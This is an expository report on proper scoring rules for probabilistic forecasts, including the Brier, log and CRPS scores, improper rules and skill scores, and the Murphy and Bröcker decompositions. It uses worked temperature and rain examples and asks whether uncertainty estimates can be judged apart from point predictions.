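# Proper scoring rules for probabilistic forecasts, and whether they can judge uncertainty apart from point predictions

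## Forecasts, scores and what it means to judge uncertainty separately

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability to every possible outcome of an uncertain event or quantity, such as tomorrow's rain or next year's inflation. A scoring rule takes the forecast and the actual outcome and returns a number that grades the forecast. The rule is proper if forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. In 1950 Glenn Brier published the first rule designed with that aim, and in 1956 John McCarthy stated the general condition. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea from meteorology to economics, where proper rules are used to elicit people's beliefs, and to public tournaments such as Good Judgement Open, which grades its entrants by Brier's rule.

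Most forecasts contain a predicted value and some estimate of how far the truth may be from it. A proper scoring rule gives the whole forecast one score. People who build forecasting systems often want to score the uncertainty estimate separately, so that a poor prediction does not count against an estimate that correctly indicated the error could be large. Whether any score can do this depends a good deal on what "separately" means.

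### One temperature, written three ways

Someone forecasting tomorrow's noon temperature can give only a single value, 25 °C. They can give an interval, 20 to 30 °C, with a probability of 90%. Or they can give a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 25 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C.

The 25 is the point prediction, a single value that represents the whole forecast, and the standard deviation of 3 is an uncertainty estimate. A forecast of "25 °C" contains no uncertainty estimate. Ziegel notes in *Proper scoring rules*, a set of lecture slides, that a single best guess does not quantify uncertainty, while an interval, a measure of variability or a full distribution does. The interval is harder to classify because its width of 10 degrees is an uncertainty estimate, but its endpoints also indicate where the temperature is likely to be, and most readers will guess 25 although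 the forecaster never wrote it. The normal distribution is a predictive distribution, and the other two forecasts follow from it because its mean is 25 and about 90% of its probability lies between 20 and 30. It also gives probabilities that the shorter forms leave open, such as the chance of passing 29 °C, which is about one in eleven.

Point predictions also need care because a distribution can be summarised in several ways. The mean and median coincide for a bell curve but differ for a skewed distribution. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulates a volatile daily asset price and compares a statistician, who knows the process and always forecasts its true mean, with a pessimist, who forecasts 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 days the pessimist had the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. This happened because the median minimises expected absolute error, and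 the median price was less than half the mean. A forecaster who knew the process and issued the median scored 0.86. Gneiting advises either telling forecasters beforehand which error measure will apply, or asking them for a named summary, such as the mean, and using a measure that the true value of that summary minimises on average. Statisticians call a summary elicitable if there is a measure that only its true value minimises on average.

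### Proper and strictly proper

F is the forecast distribution, y is the outcome and S(F, y) is the score. Scores here are penalties, so lower is better. Some papers use the opposite sign. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), whose general theory much later work builds on, treats scores as rewards that a forecaster tries to maximise. Waghmare and Ziegel report that most recent work has switched to penalties, and remark that scoring rules should then be called loss functions.

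The expected score S(F, G) is the average penalty that the forecast F would collect if outcomes came from the distribution G. A scoring rule is proper if

S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for every F and G,

and strictly proper if equality holds only when F and G are the same distribution. Gneiting, in slides from 2004, explains the condition as a business arrangement. A consultant whose best assessment is G hands a client the forecast F. The client expects F to equal G, but the consultant has reason to oblige only if no other forecast has a lower expected penalty. Under a proper rule nothing beats the honest report, though other reports may tie with it. Strict propriety removes the ties. Gneiting and Raftery go on to characterise every proper rule by means of convex functions.

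Because of such ties, a proper score can ignore the uncertainty estimate. Absolute error, which Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) write in *Verification* as the distance between the median of F and the outcome y, does not depend on the spread of F. Suppose three forecasters all state normal distributions centred on 25 °C, with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 6 °C. If the temperature reaches 29 °C, each receives a penalty of 4, although the first gave a day that warm a chance of only about one in 30,000. Their penalties are equal for every other outcome too, so their expected penalties are also equal. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, shows that the derivative of the expected penalty with respect to the stated median m is 2G(m) − 1, where G(m) is the probability of an outcome at or below m. This is zero when m is the true median. Absolute error is therefore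 proper, and a forecaster gains nothing by misstating the median, but the score does not penalise misstating the spread.

Squared error behaves the same way with the mean in place of the median, so in Gneiting's terms it is proper but not strictly proper. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to uncertainty in neural networks, instead lists it among the scores that are not proper, because it evaluates only the mean and ignores the standard deviation.

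Lindgren examines one attempted repair, which adds the stated variance to the squared error as a penalty for spread. This rule is improper. If the forecaster has the mean right, the expected penalty is the true variance plus the stated variance, so it is lowest when the forecaster states a variance of zero. The table gives expected penalties for the three temperature forecasters when the true distribution is normal with mean 25 °C and standard deviation 3 °C. Its last column uses the log score, which is strictly proper and equals the negative logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome.

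| Stated standard deviation | Absolute error | Squared error plus stated variance | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 2.39 | 10 | 5.42 |
| 3 °C (true value) | 2.39 | 18 | 2.52 |
| 6 °C | 2.39 | 45 | 2.84 |

Only the log score is lowest for the honest forecaster. It also penalizes claiming a third of the true spread much more than claiming double.

Propriety concerns expected scores, but an evaluator has only a finite record to average over. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen drew outcomes from a skewed distribution and compared five forecasters, one of whom issued the true distribution. Over 1,000 forecasts, the true distribution came third on both the absolute error and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a strictly proper rule for numerical outcomes. Over a million forecasts, the true distribution and a close estimate of it came out best on every score. Waghmare and Ziegel point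 out that two proper rules can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders however long the record, so choosing a rule partly means choosing which faults matter. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the manual of the scoringrules software library, advises picking a rule that fits one's own view of what makes a forecast good.

### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes. Of all the days to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, about 70% turn out wet. Sharpness is the concentration of the predictive distributions: a standard deviation of 1 °C is sharper than one of 3 °C. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, stress that calibration is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, while sharpness belongs to the forecasts alone, so that one can measure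 it before anything has happened. Their rule for forecasters is "the sharper the better, subject to calibration". (Calibration itself comes in several kinds, which can come apart.)

A forecast can easily be calibrated without being sharp. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of forecasting Seattle's maximum temperature on Independence Day by repeating a smoothed version of the city's historical record for 4 July. This climatological forecast is calibrated by construction, but it is the same whatever the weather on 3 July.

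A strictly proper score assesses a forecast's predicted values and uncertainty estimates together. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes proper scores as penalising miscalibration, excess spread and errors of location jointly, and treats separate tests of bias, or of how often intervals contain the outcome, as partial diagnostics. A combined score is convenient for choosing the best forecast, but a bad average score does not show whether the predicted values or the uncertainty estimates were at fault.

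*A Novel Regression Loss for Non-Parametric Uncertainty Optimization* (2021) applies the complaint to neural networks that predict numerical values. Machine-learning researchers usually evaluate such networks by the log score, which they call negative log-likelihood. Suppose two networks both estimate the size of their own errors correctly, but one network's errors are three times as large. Its average log score is then worse by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, even though its uncertainty estimates are just as accurate.

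### Four readings of "separately"

The wish to judge an uncertainty estimate separately can mean at least four things:

1. Hold the point predictions fixed and vary only the uncertainty estimate.
2. Split a total score into parts, one of which concerns uncertainty.
3. Use a score that depends on the uncertainty estimate and the outcome, with no point prediction in it.
4. Rank the uncertainty estimates of forecasters whose point predictions differ.

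This report tests these readings on seven cases, from rain forecasts to the confidence that people and language models attach to their answers. A method might succeed on one reading and fail on another.

In practice, forecasters often choose an uncertainty estimate for a point prediction that is already fixed. For example, a weather service that has settled on a forecast of 25 °C must decide whether to publish a standard deviation of 3 °C or 6 °C with it. The rows of the table above show this kind of comparison when the shared mean is correct. In real forecasting the mean may be wrong, and then it is less clear which uncertainty estimate is best.

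Splitting a score means dividing the average penalty over a long record of forecasts into components. Gneiting and colleagues note that Brier's rule for yes/no events can be split this way into calibration and refinement components. It is hard to decide what the calibration component measures. A forecaster who states the right standard deviation every day but centres every forecast two degrees too high is miscalibrated, and most people would say the fault is in the point prediction.

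The most literal reading of judging uncertainty separately removes the point prediction from the score. If the forecaster submits only "standard deviation 3 °C" and the temperature turns out to be 29 °C, the penalty can depend only on 3 and 29. Some published measures come close to this but still use the point prediction. *Approaching Neural Network Uncertainty Realism* (2021) uses the ratio (y − μ)²/σ², the squared error divided by the stated variance, to check whether the stated uncertainty matches the size of the errors. The formula includes the predicted value μ because the error can't be computed without it.

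Machine-learning researchers more often want to compare uncertainty estimates across systems that predict different values. For example, if one service forecasts 25 °C with a standard deviation of 3 °C and another forecasts 22 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, the evaluator wants to know whose uncertainty estimate is better, regardless of whose forecast was closer to the truth. *Approaching Neural Network Uncertainty Realism* likewise seeks a measure under which even poor predictions can have perfectly realistic uncertainties. *Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2020) tries to remove the effect of accuracy by subtraction. For a given list of prediction errors, the average log score has a minimum, which a method would reach if the variance it stated for each molecule equalled the squared error of its prediction. The paper therefore examines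 both each method's score and how far that score lies above the method's own minimum.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. If one service forecasts a settled summer and another a stormy autumn, the difference between their averages reflects both how predictable the weather was and how well each service predicted it.

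## The strictly proper scoring rules of Gneiting and Raftery

The log score in the temperature table belongs to a large family of rules that meteorologists and statisticians took more than fifty years to describe in full. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was concerned about forecasters who improved their scores by "hedging", or forecasting something other than what they thought would happen. He proposed a score that gave them no reason to hedge, and illustrated it with ten real rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who gave the same probability every time would have done best with 30%, which scores 0.42, while 20% scores 0.44. Some colleagues criticised the method at first, which Brier attributed partly to their disillusionment at how seldom they could forecast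 rain with confidence.

I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952. According to *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006), he also proposed making the UK Met Office's budget depend on it. John McCarthy characterised proper rules for a finite list of outcomes in 1956, and Leonard Savage developed the result in 1971 as part of a theory of personal probability. James Matheson and Robert Winkler introduced the CRPS in 1976. Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 theorem covers all of these cases, whether the outcome is a category, a number or something more complicated.

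### A curve and its tangents

The theorem is easiest to see for a yes/no event such as rain tomorrow. A forecaster states the probability p and pays S(p, 1) if it rains and S(p, 0) if it stays dry. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0).

For each forecast p, the expected penalty plotted against q is a straight line from S(p, 0) at q = 0 to S(p, 1) at q = 1. A forecaster who believes that the probability of rain is q chooses the forecast whose line is lowest at that point.

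The lowest available height at each q forms a curve, H(q). Because this curve is the lower edge of a set of straight lines, it is concave, meaning that it can only bend downwards, like an arch. If the rule is proper, the line for the forecast p is among the lowest at q = p, so it touches the curve there and lies on or above it everywhere else, which makes it a tangent. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at only one point, and the honest forecast is the only best one.

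The general theorem is that a regular scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when its expected penalty under honest reporting is a strictly concave function H of the forecast, and the penalties for each forecast form a tangent to H at that forecast. "Regular" means that an honest forecast always has a finite expected penalty, although a dishonest forecast's may be infinite. Gneiting and Raftery use rewards instead of penalties, so their function is convex and the tangents lie below it.

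For the yes/no event the tangent's two end points give the penalties directly:

S(p, 1) = H(p) + (1 − p) H′(p),
S(p, 0) = H(p) − p H′(p),

where H′(p) is the slope of the arch at p. Anyone can therefore make a strictly proper rule by drawing a smooth arch with no straight parts. Take H(p) = p(1 − p), whose slope is 1 − 2p. The penalty when it rains is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(1 − 2p), which simplifies to (1 − p)². The penalty when it stays dry is p(1 − p) − p(1 − 2p), which simplifies to p². These are the two values of the Brier score, (p − y)².

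A forecaster who says 70% receives a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not. If the true chance is 50%, the expected penalty is 0.29, the height of that line at 0.5. The arch's height there is 0.25, so the misstatement raises the expected penalty by 0.04.

Gneiting and Raftery classify the zero-one score as proper but not strictly proper. The penalty is 1 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely does not happen and 0 if it does, so the score depends on the predicted outcome but not on the forecaster's stated confidence in it. H(p) is then the smaller of p and 1 − p, a tent-shaped curve with two straight sides. All forecasts above one half share the same line, so a forecaster who believes 70% has the same expected penalty whether they say 51%, 70% or 99%.

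In 1989 Mark Schervish interpreted proper scoring rules for yes/no events as total losses over many decisions. For example, people might use a rain forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Someone with threshold t carries one if the stated probability of rain exceeds t, loses t by carrying it on a dry day, and loses 1 − t by getting wet without it. If people's thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their total loss is half the Brier score. If the thresholds are concentrated towards 0 and 1, with density proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), the total is the log score. Apart from some technical conditions, every proper rule for a yes/no event is a total of this kind, so choosing a rule means choosing how much weight to give each threshold.

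### Entropy and divergence

The height of the arch is called the entropy of the scoring rule. It is the lowest expected penalty that any forecaster can achieve when outcomes come from the distribution G:

H(G) = S(G, G).

The divergence is the extra expected penalty for forecasting F instead:

d(F, G) = S(F, G) − S(G, G).

In the drawing, the divergence is the gap between the tangent and the arch. Every expected score is the sum of the entropy and the divergence. For the Brier score, the entropy is q(1 − q) and the divergence is (p − q)², so the 0.29 in the example above is 0.25 plus 0.04. Even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.25 on a day when the chance of rain is 50%, but only 0.09 when it is 90%. Only the divergence measures the forecaster's mistake, and an evaluator usually cannot compute it without knowing the true distribution.

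For the log score, the entropy is Shannon's entropy from information theory and the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the true distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the forecast is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, the divergence is

log(s/σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)²)/(2s²) − 1/2.

This explains the last column of the earlier temperature table. The honest forecaster's penalty of 2.52 is entirely entropy. The penalty was 2.90 higher for the forecaster who claimed 1 °C instead of 3 °C, and 0.32 higher for the one who claimed 6 °C.

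The formula also shows why a strictly proper score does not separate errors in the point prediction from errors in the uncertainty estimate. A forecast with the right standard deviation of 3 °C but a mean that is 2 °C off has a divergence of 0.22. A forecast with the right mean but a standard deviation of about 5.2 °C has the same divergence, so the two have equal expected scores.

### Scores for a list of outcomes

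A forecast for an event with several possible outcomes is a list of probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. If outcome i happens, the three best-known strictly proper penalties are as follows.

| Score | Penalty when outcome i happens | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | sum over j of (pⱼ − yⱼ)², with yᵢ = 1 and the other yⱼ = 0 | 1 − sum of pⱼ² |
| Spherical | −pᵢ / √(sum of pⱼ²) | −√(sum of pⱼ²) |
| Log | −log pᵢ | −sum of pⱼ log pⱼ |

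With two outcomes, this version of the Brier score, which is Brier's original, equals 2(p − y)². The spherical score is, apart from its sign, the cosine of the angle between the forecast and the outcome as vectors.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) compares scores on an imaginary football match between Brazil and Ghana, which Brazil wins. One person gave 50% to a Brazilian win and 50% to a draw. Another gave 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss. Both have a log score of 0.69, because the log score depends only on the probability of what happened. The Brier score, which the paper halves, is 0.25 for the first person and 0.19 for the second, because it also penalises putting all the remaining probability on one outcome. The second person also does better on the spherical score, with −0.81 against −0.71. A third person who was certain of a draw gets the worst possible Brier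 score and an infinite log score.

A score is local if it depends on the forecast only through the probability, or the density, given to the actual outcome. José Bernardo proved in 1979 that for numerical outcomes the log score is essentially the only smooth local score that is proper. He also defended locality, arguing that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they give to a small interval around the true value. Bröcker and Smith answer that other features of a forecast can matter, such as how smooth the density is, and that an evaluator who must grade forecasts that gave zero probability to what happened needs a different score.

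Atmospheric scientists also object that the Brier score gives no credit for near misses. In the football example it gives the second person the better score, although the first person had ruled out a loss, and a draw is closer to a win than a loss is. The ranked probability score takes distance into account by scoring cumulative probabilities, in this case the probability of a loss and the probability of a loss or a draw. The squared errors then add up to 0.25 for the first person and 0.29 for the second, so the first person does better. The CRPS does the same thing with infinitely many categories.

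### The continuous ranked probability score

Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below x. For an outcome y,

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. At each threshold x the forecast contains a yes/no forecast, and the integral adds up the Brier scores of all of them. Take the normal forecast for tomorrow's noon temperature with mean 25 °C and standard deviation 3 °C, and suppose the temperature reaches 29 °C. At a threshold of 28 °C the forecast gave 84% to staying at or below it. That did not happen, so the threshold contributes 0.84², or 0.71. At 30 °C the forecast gave 95%, the temperature did stay below, and the contribution is only 0.002.

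The same score has a second form, with X and X′ standing for two independent draws from the forecast distribution:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The first term is the average distance from the forecast's draws to the outcome. The second is half the average distance between two draws, which offsets the first term's penalty for stating a spread. Many weather forecasts consist of a few computer simulations, and a meteorologist can use this form to score them directly. The CRPS has the same unit as the outcome because both terms are distances. If the forecast is a single value, the second term is zero and the score reduces to absolute error.

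For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, write z = (y − μ)/σ, and let φ and Φ be the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Then

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ],
log score = log σ + ½ log(2π) + z²/2.

In the example, z is 4/3. The log score is 1.10 + 0.92 + 0.89 = 2.91. The bracket in the CRPS is 1.09 + 0.33 − 0.56 = 0.85, and multiplying by 3 gives 2.56 °C. A forecaster who had said only "25 °C" would have had a CRPS of 4 °C. The table also includes the forecasters who stated standard deviations of 1 and 6 °C. Its last column gives the expected CRPS if the true standard deviation is 3 °C.

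| Stated standard deviation | Log score at 29 °C | CRPS at 29 °C | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 8.92 | 3.44 | 1.96 |
| 3 °C (true value) | 2.91 | 2.56 | 1.69 |
| 6 °C | 2.93 | 2.43 | 1.97 |

On this warm day, the forecaster who overstated the spread has the lowest CRPS, but the honest forecaster has the lowest expected score (last column). The overconfident forecast affects the log score far more than the CRPS.

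The CRPS also works when a forecast has no density. Rainfall forecasts, for example, usually give a positive probability to exactly zero rain, which no ordinary density can express. The log score has a related weakness when outcomes are recorded as round numbers. A forecaster can then lower the log score without knowing anything more, by putting a tall, thin spike of density on each value that might appear. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem occurred in a 2005 competition on predictive uncertainty. Scores that use cumulative probabilities avoid it, because a thin spike adds almost nothing to F(x).

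### Energy, kernel and quantile scores

The form with expected distances extends to forecasts of several quantities at once, such as tomorrow's temperature in two towns. The energy score replaces the absolute difference by the straight-line distance between points, raised to a power β:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖^β − ½ E‖X − X′‖^β.

The energy score is strictly proper for every β between 0 and 2. For a single quantity with β = 1, it is the CRPS. At β = 2 in one dimension, the first term becomes the squared error of the mean plus the forecast variance, and the second term subtracts that variance. The score is still proper, but it depends only on the squared error of the mean and no longer evaluates the uncertainty estimate.

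Other measures of dissimilarity can replace distance if they are negative definite, a condition that guarantees the resulting rule is proper. Rules of this form are called kernel scores. Gneiting and Raftery obtain the Brier score by setting the dissimilarity between rain and no rain to a constant. Using the angle between two directions gives a score for forecasts of wind direction, under which 350° and 10° are only 20° apart.

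Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under mild conditions, kernel scores are the only proper rules with a symmetric divergence. Under the CRPS, which is a kernel score, claiming a standard deviation of 1 °C when the truth is 3 °C adds 0.27 °C to the expected score, and the reverse mistake adds the same amount. Under the log score, the first mistake adds 2.90 and the reverse adds 0.65. Waghmare and Ziegel also show that the CRPS is, up to a constant factor, the only kernel score for numbers that stays the same when the scale is shifted and changes in proportion when the unit changes. Energy scores respond weakly to errors in how the forecast quantities vary together. Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill proposed a variogram score that detects such errors better, but it is not strictly proper.

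Some forecasters give only a quantile, a value that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability α. If the forecast is r, the penalty is

α(y − r) if y is above r, and (1 − α)(r − y) if it is below.

For α = 0.9, each degree by which the temperature exceeds the forecast is penalized nine times as heavily as each degree by which it falls short. The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to r is G(r) − α, so the expected penalty is smallest when the true probability of staying below r is α. In the temperature example, the 90% quantile is 28.8 °C. At α = 0.5 the penalty is half the absolute error, and the best forecast is the median. A full distribution specifies every quantile, and integrating the quantile penalties over all levels and doubling the result gives the CRPS. The endpoints of a prediction interval are also quantiles, so the same penalties yield a proper score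 for intervals.

### Plausible rules that are improper

The linear score is perhaps the simplest way to grade a probability forecast. It rewards the forecaster in proportion to the probability given to what happened. For a forecast p of rain, the penalty is 1 − p if it rains and p if it does not. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, use this score as an example of an improper rule. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, or 0.7 − 0.4p. This is 0.42 for an honest forecast of 70% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%. A forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by forecasting 100% for any belief above one half and 0% for any belief below it.

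The version for numerical outcomes, which rewards the forecast density at the outcome, fails for the same reason. In the temperature example, an honest forecaster expects a reward of 0.094, while one who states a spread of 1 °C instead of 3 °C expects 0.126. The expected reward keeps growing as the stated spread shrinks towards zero. Bröcker and Smith prove that this happens in general, because a narrow spike placed where the true density is above its average beats the true distribution. If the true density is flat, the score cannot distinguish between forecasts. Doubling the linear score and subtracting the integral of the squared density, which penalizes narrow spikes, gives a strictly proper reward called the quadratic score, the numerical counterpart of the Brier score.

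Squared error plus stated variance, the improper rule that Lindgren examined, has a history in statistics under the name "predictive model choice criterion". Purushottam Laud and Joseph Ibrahim proposed it in 1995, and Alan Gelfand and Sujit Ghosh in 1998, for choosing between models:

sum of (μᵢ − yᵢ)² + sum of σᵢ².

The predictive model choice criterion adds the squared error of the forecast mean to the forecast variance, so it has one term for accuracy and one for uncertainty. But the variance term does not depend on the outcome, so the data cannot show that a stated variance is too small, and claiming no uncertainty always scores best. Gneiting and Raftery find the same flaw in a sideways version of the continuous ranked probability score, which integrates the squared distance between the outcome and each forecast quantile and equals the criterion for a single outcome.

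Comparing this with a proper rule shows what is missing. The Dawid-Sebastiani score, which for normal forecasts ranks forecasters exactly as the log score does, is

(y − μ)²/σ² + log σ².

This score also has a term, log σ², that contains no outcome and favours small variances. The other term is the squared error divided by the stated variance, so it grows as that variance shrinks. If the mean is right and the true variance is v, the expected score is v/σ² + log σ², which is lowest when σ² equals v. An outcome can affect the score of an uncertainty estimate only through a term that contains both, and here that term also contains the point prediction.

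Improper rules cause trouble even when no human forecaster is tempted to misreport. Bröcker and Smith argue that their main fault is inconsistency. An improper score may rank another forecast above one that is exactly right, and anyone can check whether a score has this flaw before collecting any data. People who use scores to fit or select models face the same problem. Waghmare and Ziegel mention two scores for forecasts of survival times, the survival-CRPS and the integrated Brier score, which David Rindt and colleagues showed in 2022 to be improper.

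### Skill scores

Average penalties are hard to interpret by themselves, so meteorologists often report a skill score. When a perfect forecast has a penalty of zero, it is

1 − (forecaster's average penalty)/(average penalty of a reference forecast).

The reference forecast in a skill score is usually the climatological forecast. A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference, and negative values are worse. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores, which divide one average by another, are generally improper even if the underlying score is proper.

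The reason is that the reference penalty also depends on the outcomes. Suppose the climatological chance of rain is 20%. Under the Brier score, the reference forecast's penalty is 0.64 when it rains and 0.04 when it does not. Dividing by these penalties makes the forecaster's errors on a dry day count sixteen times as much as errors on a wet day. A forecaster who is judged on one day and believes the chance of rain is 50% does best by stating 6%. If the penalties are averaged over two independent days, each with a believed 50% chance of rain, the best forecast is 14%. Over thirty days it is about 48%.

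As the record grows, the reference penalty approaches a constant and the advantage of hedging disappears. Allan Murphy showed this for the Brier skill score in 1973, and a 2004 claim that the score is exactly proper was mistaken. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that if the reference penalty is a fixed number calculated from different data, dividing by it only rescales the score and leaves it proper.

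Gneiting and Raftery also show that a strictly proper score cannot be equitable if it is an average of penalties for individual forecasts. An equitable score gives all unskilled forecasts, such as stating the same probability every day, the same expected score, so "no skill" has one unambiguous value. In the drawing, this would require the lines for all forecasts to cross at one point above the long-run frequency of rain. Under a strictly proper rule, only the line for that frequency touches the arch there, and all others pass above it. A forecasting system can therefore have negative skill against a constant climatological forecast and positive skill against random probabilities.

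The top of the scale is also misleading, because a skill of 1 requires knowing every outcome in advance. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* argues that uncertainty about the initial conditions, which forecasters cannot control, often makes this perfect score unattainable. The best score a forecaster can expect is the entropy, which is above zero for uncertain events.

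### What later work added

In 2007 Gneiting and Raftery recommended proper scores for fitting models as well as for grading forecasts. Waghmare and Ziegel's 2025 review gives the two uses equal weight. It includes a theorem that a rule is strictly proper exactly when minimising its average score recovers the right distribution for each set of circumstances, such as the temperature distribution for each weather pattern. Minimising average squared error recovers only the mean in each case.

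The review also covers local rules that use the slope and curvature of the density near the outcome as well as its height. The best known, the Hyvärinen score, does not change when the density is multiplied by a constant, so it can fit models whose densities are known only up to a constant factor. Researchers use it this way to train the diffusion models that generate images and audio.

The review also describes a limit that applies to every rule in this family. Jonas Brehmer and Kirstin Strokorb showed in 2019, under weak conditions, that for any distribution of a numerical outcome there is another with a different tail whose expected score is as close as one likes. The true distribution still has the best expected score, but a forecaster who seriously misjudges the chance of extreme outcomes may do almost as well.

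## Rain forecasts: splitting the Brier score into parts

For a yes/no event such as rain, an evaluator can split the average Brier score into parts and check whether one of them measures the quality of the uncertainty estimate by itself. Allan Murphy published the standard three-term split in 1973, with a long derivation that used quadratic equations and geometry. Siegert derives the same terms in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* by comparing three sets of forecasts for the same days.

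### Murphy's three terms

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain on 40 days, and it rains on 20 of them. On another 60 days the forecaster gives a 10% chance, and it rains on 6. Each 60% forecast gets a penalty of 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it doesn't, so the penalties for those 40 days total 10.4. The penalties for the other 60 days total 5.4. The average penalty over all 100 days is 0.158.

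Someone who knows nothing about the weather but has kept the record could relabel the forecasts. Rain fell on half of the days marked 60%, so those become 50%, while the 10% forecasts matched the frequency of rain and stay as they are. The relabelled forecasts have an average penalty of 0.154. A person who has only the list of outcomes can state the overall frequency of rain, 26%, every day, for an average penalty of 0.1924. Murphy's terms are differences between these averages:

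reliability = 0.158 − 0.154 = 0.004,
resolution = 0.1924 − 0.154 = 0.0384,
uncertainty = 0.1924.

The forecaster's score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, which gives back 0.158.

Anyone can add and subtract three scores in this way. With the Brier score, however, the terms are also averages of squared distances. Let p be the stated probability for a group of days, f the frequency of rain in that group, and w the group's share of all days. The average penalty within the group is the Brier score's divergence plus its entropy, with f in place of the true probability:

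(p − f)² + f(1 − f).

Averaging the first piece over all groups gives the reliability term, the sum of w(p − f)², which here is 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0² = 0.004. The second piece, f(1 − f), is the variance of the outcomes within the group if a wet day counts as 1 and a dry day as 0. Write r for the overall frequency of rain. The variance of the whole record, r(1 − r), equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between them, so

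sum of w f(1 − f) = r(1 − r) − sum of w(f − r)².

The last sum is the resolution, 0.4 × 0.24² + 0.6 × 0.16² = 0.0384, and r(1 − r) is 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.1924.

The reliability term measures how far the stated probabilities lie from the observed frequencies. It is zero for a calibrated forecaster, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how well the forecasts sort the days into wetter and drier groups, and a high value lowers the penalty. The uncertainty term depends only on the outcomes, not on the uncertainty the forecaster stated, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts the same days. It is largest when half the days are wet.

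The constant 26% forecast has a perfect reliability term of zero, but its resolution is also zero. Its Brier score of 0.1924 is worse than the forecaster's 0.158, because the forecaster's sorting of days lowers the score much more than the small miscalibration raises it.

The reliability term may look like the part that grades uncertainty. But for a yes/no event, a single number is both the prediction and the uncertainty estimate. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, a forecast of p has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). The forecaster who says 60% when 50% would be right has a mean that is 0.1 too high and a standard deviation of 0.49 instead of 0.50, and nobody can correct one without changing the other. There is no separate point prediction to remove from the score, so the reliability term grades the whole forecast. (A person who picks an answer to a question and adds a confidence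 in it comes closer to giving two separate things.)

### The same split for every proper score

In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score for a finite set of outcomes splits in the same way. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg had proved this for yes/no events in 1982, but few atmospheric scientists knew of their result.

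The proof uses the entropy H and the divergence d. Let F be the stated forecast, C the distribution of outcomes on the occasions when the forecaster states F, and R the overall distribution of outcomes. Given F, the expected penalty is H(C) + d(F, C). By the definition of the divergence, H(C) = S(R, C) − d(R, C). The expected penalty S(R, C) is linear in C, and the average of C over all forecasts is R, so the average of S(R, C) is S(R, R), which is H(R). Therefore

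expected score = H(R) − average of d(R, C) + average of d(F, C).

These are uncertainty, resolution and reliability again. The table applies the formula to the 100 days.

| Forecast and score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 10%, Brier score | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.192 | 0.158 |
| Constant 26%, Brier score | 0 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| 60% and 10%, log score | 0.008 | 0.101 | 0.573 | 0.480 |
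| Constant 26%, log score | 0 | 0 | 0.573 | 0.573 |

For numerical outcomes, the reliability term includes errors in the point prediction as well as in the spread. Siegert split the CRPS of forecasts of average European summer temperature for 1983 to 2009, each consisting of 24 computer simulations. He first removed a warm bias of 0.64 °C, which he regarded as a trivial fault. The reliability term was then 0.0016 °C out of a total of 0.138 °C. If he had left the bias in, the term would have been many times larger.

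The other two terms depend on the evaluator's choice of reference forecast. When Siegert used the climatological forecast, the resolution was 0.079 °C. But European summers warmed over the period, so a forecast based on the previous summer's temperature was a better reference. With that reference, the resolution of the same forecasts fell to 0.043 °C.

Bröcker also related resolution to sufficiency, a way of comparing how well informed forecasters are without using scores. One forecaster is "sufficient" for another if they could use only their own forecasts and some random draws to produce forecasts with the same statistical properties as the other's. The forecaster who states 60% and 10% is sufficient for the one who always states 26%, because imitating a constant forecast takes no information. A sufficient forecaster has at least as much resolution as the other under every proper score.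 If neither is sufficient for the other, which one has more resolution may depend on the score.

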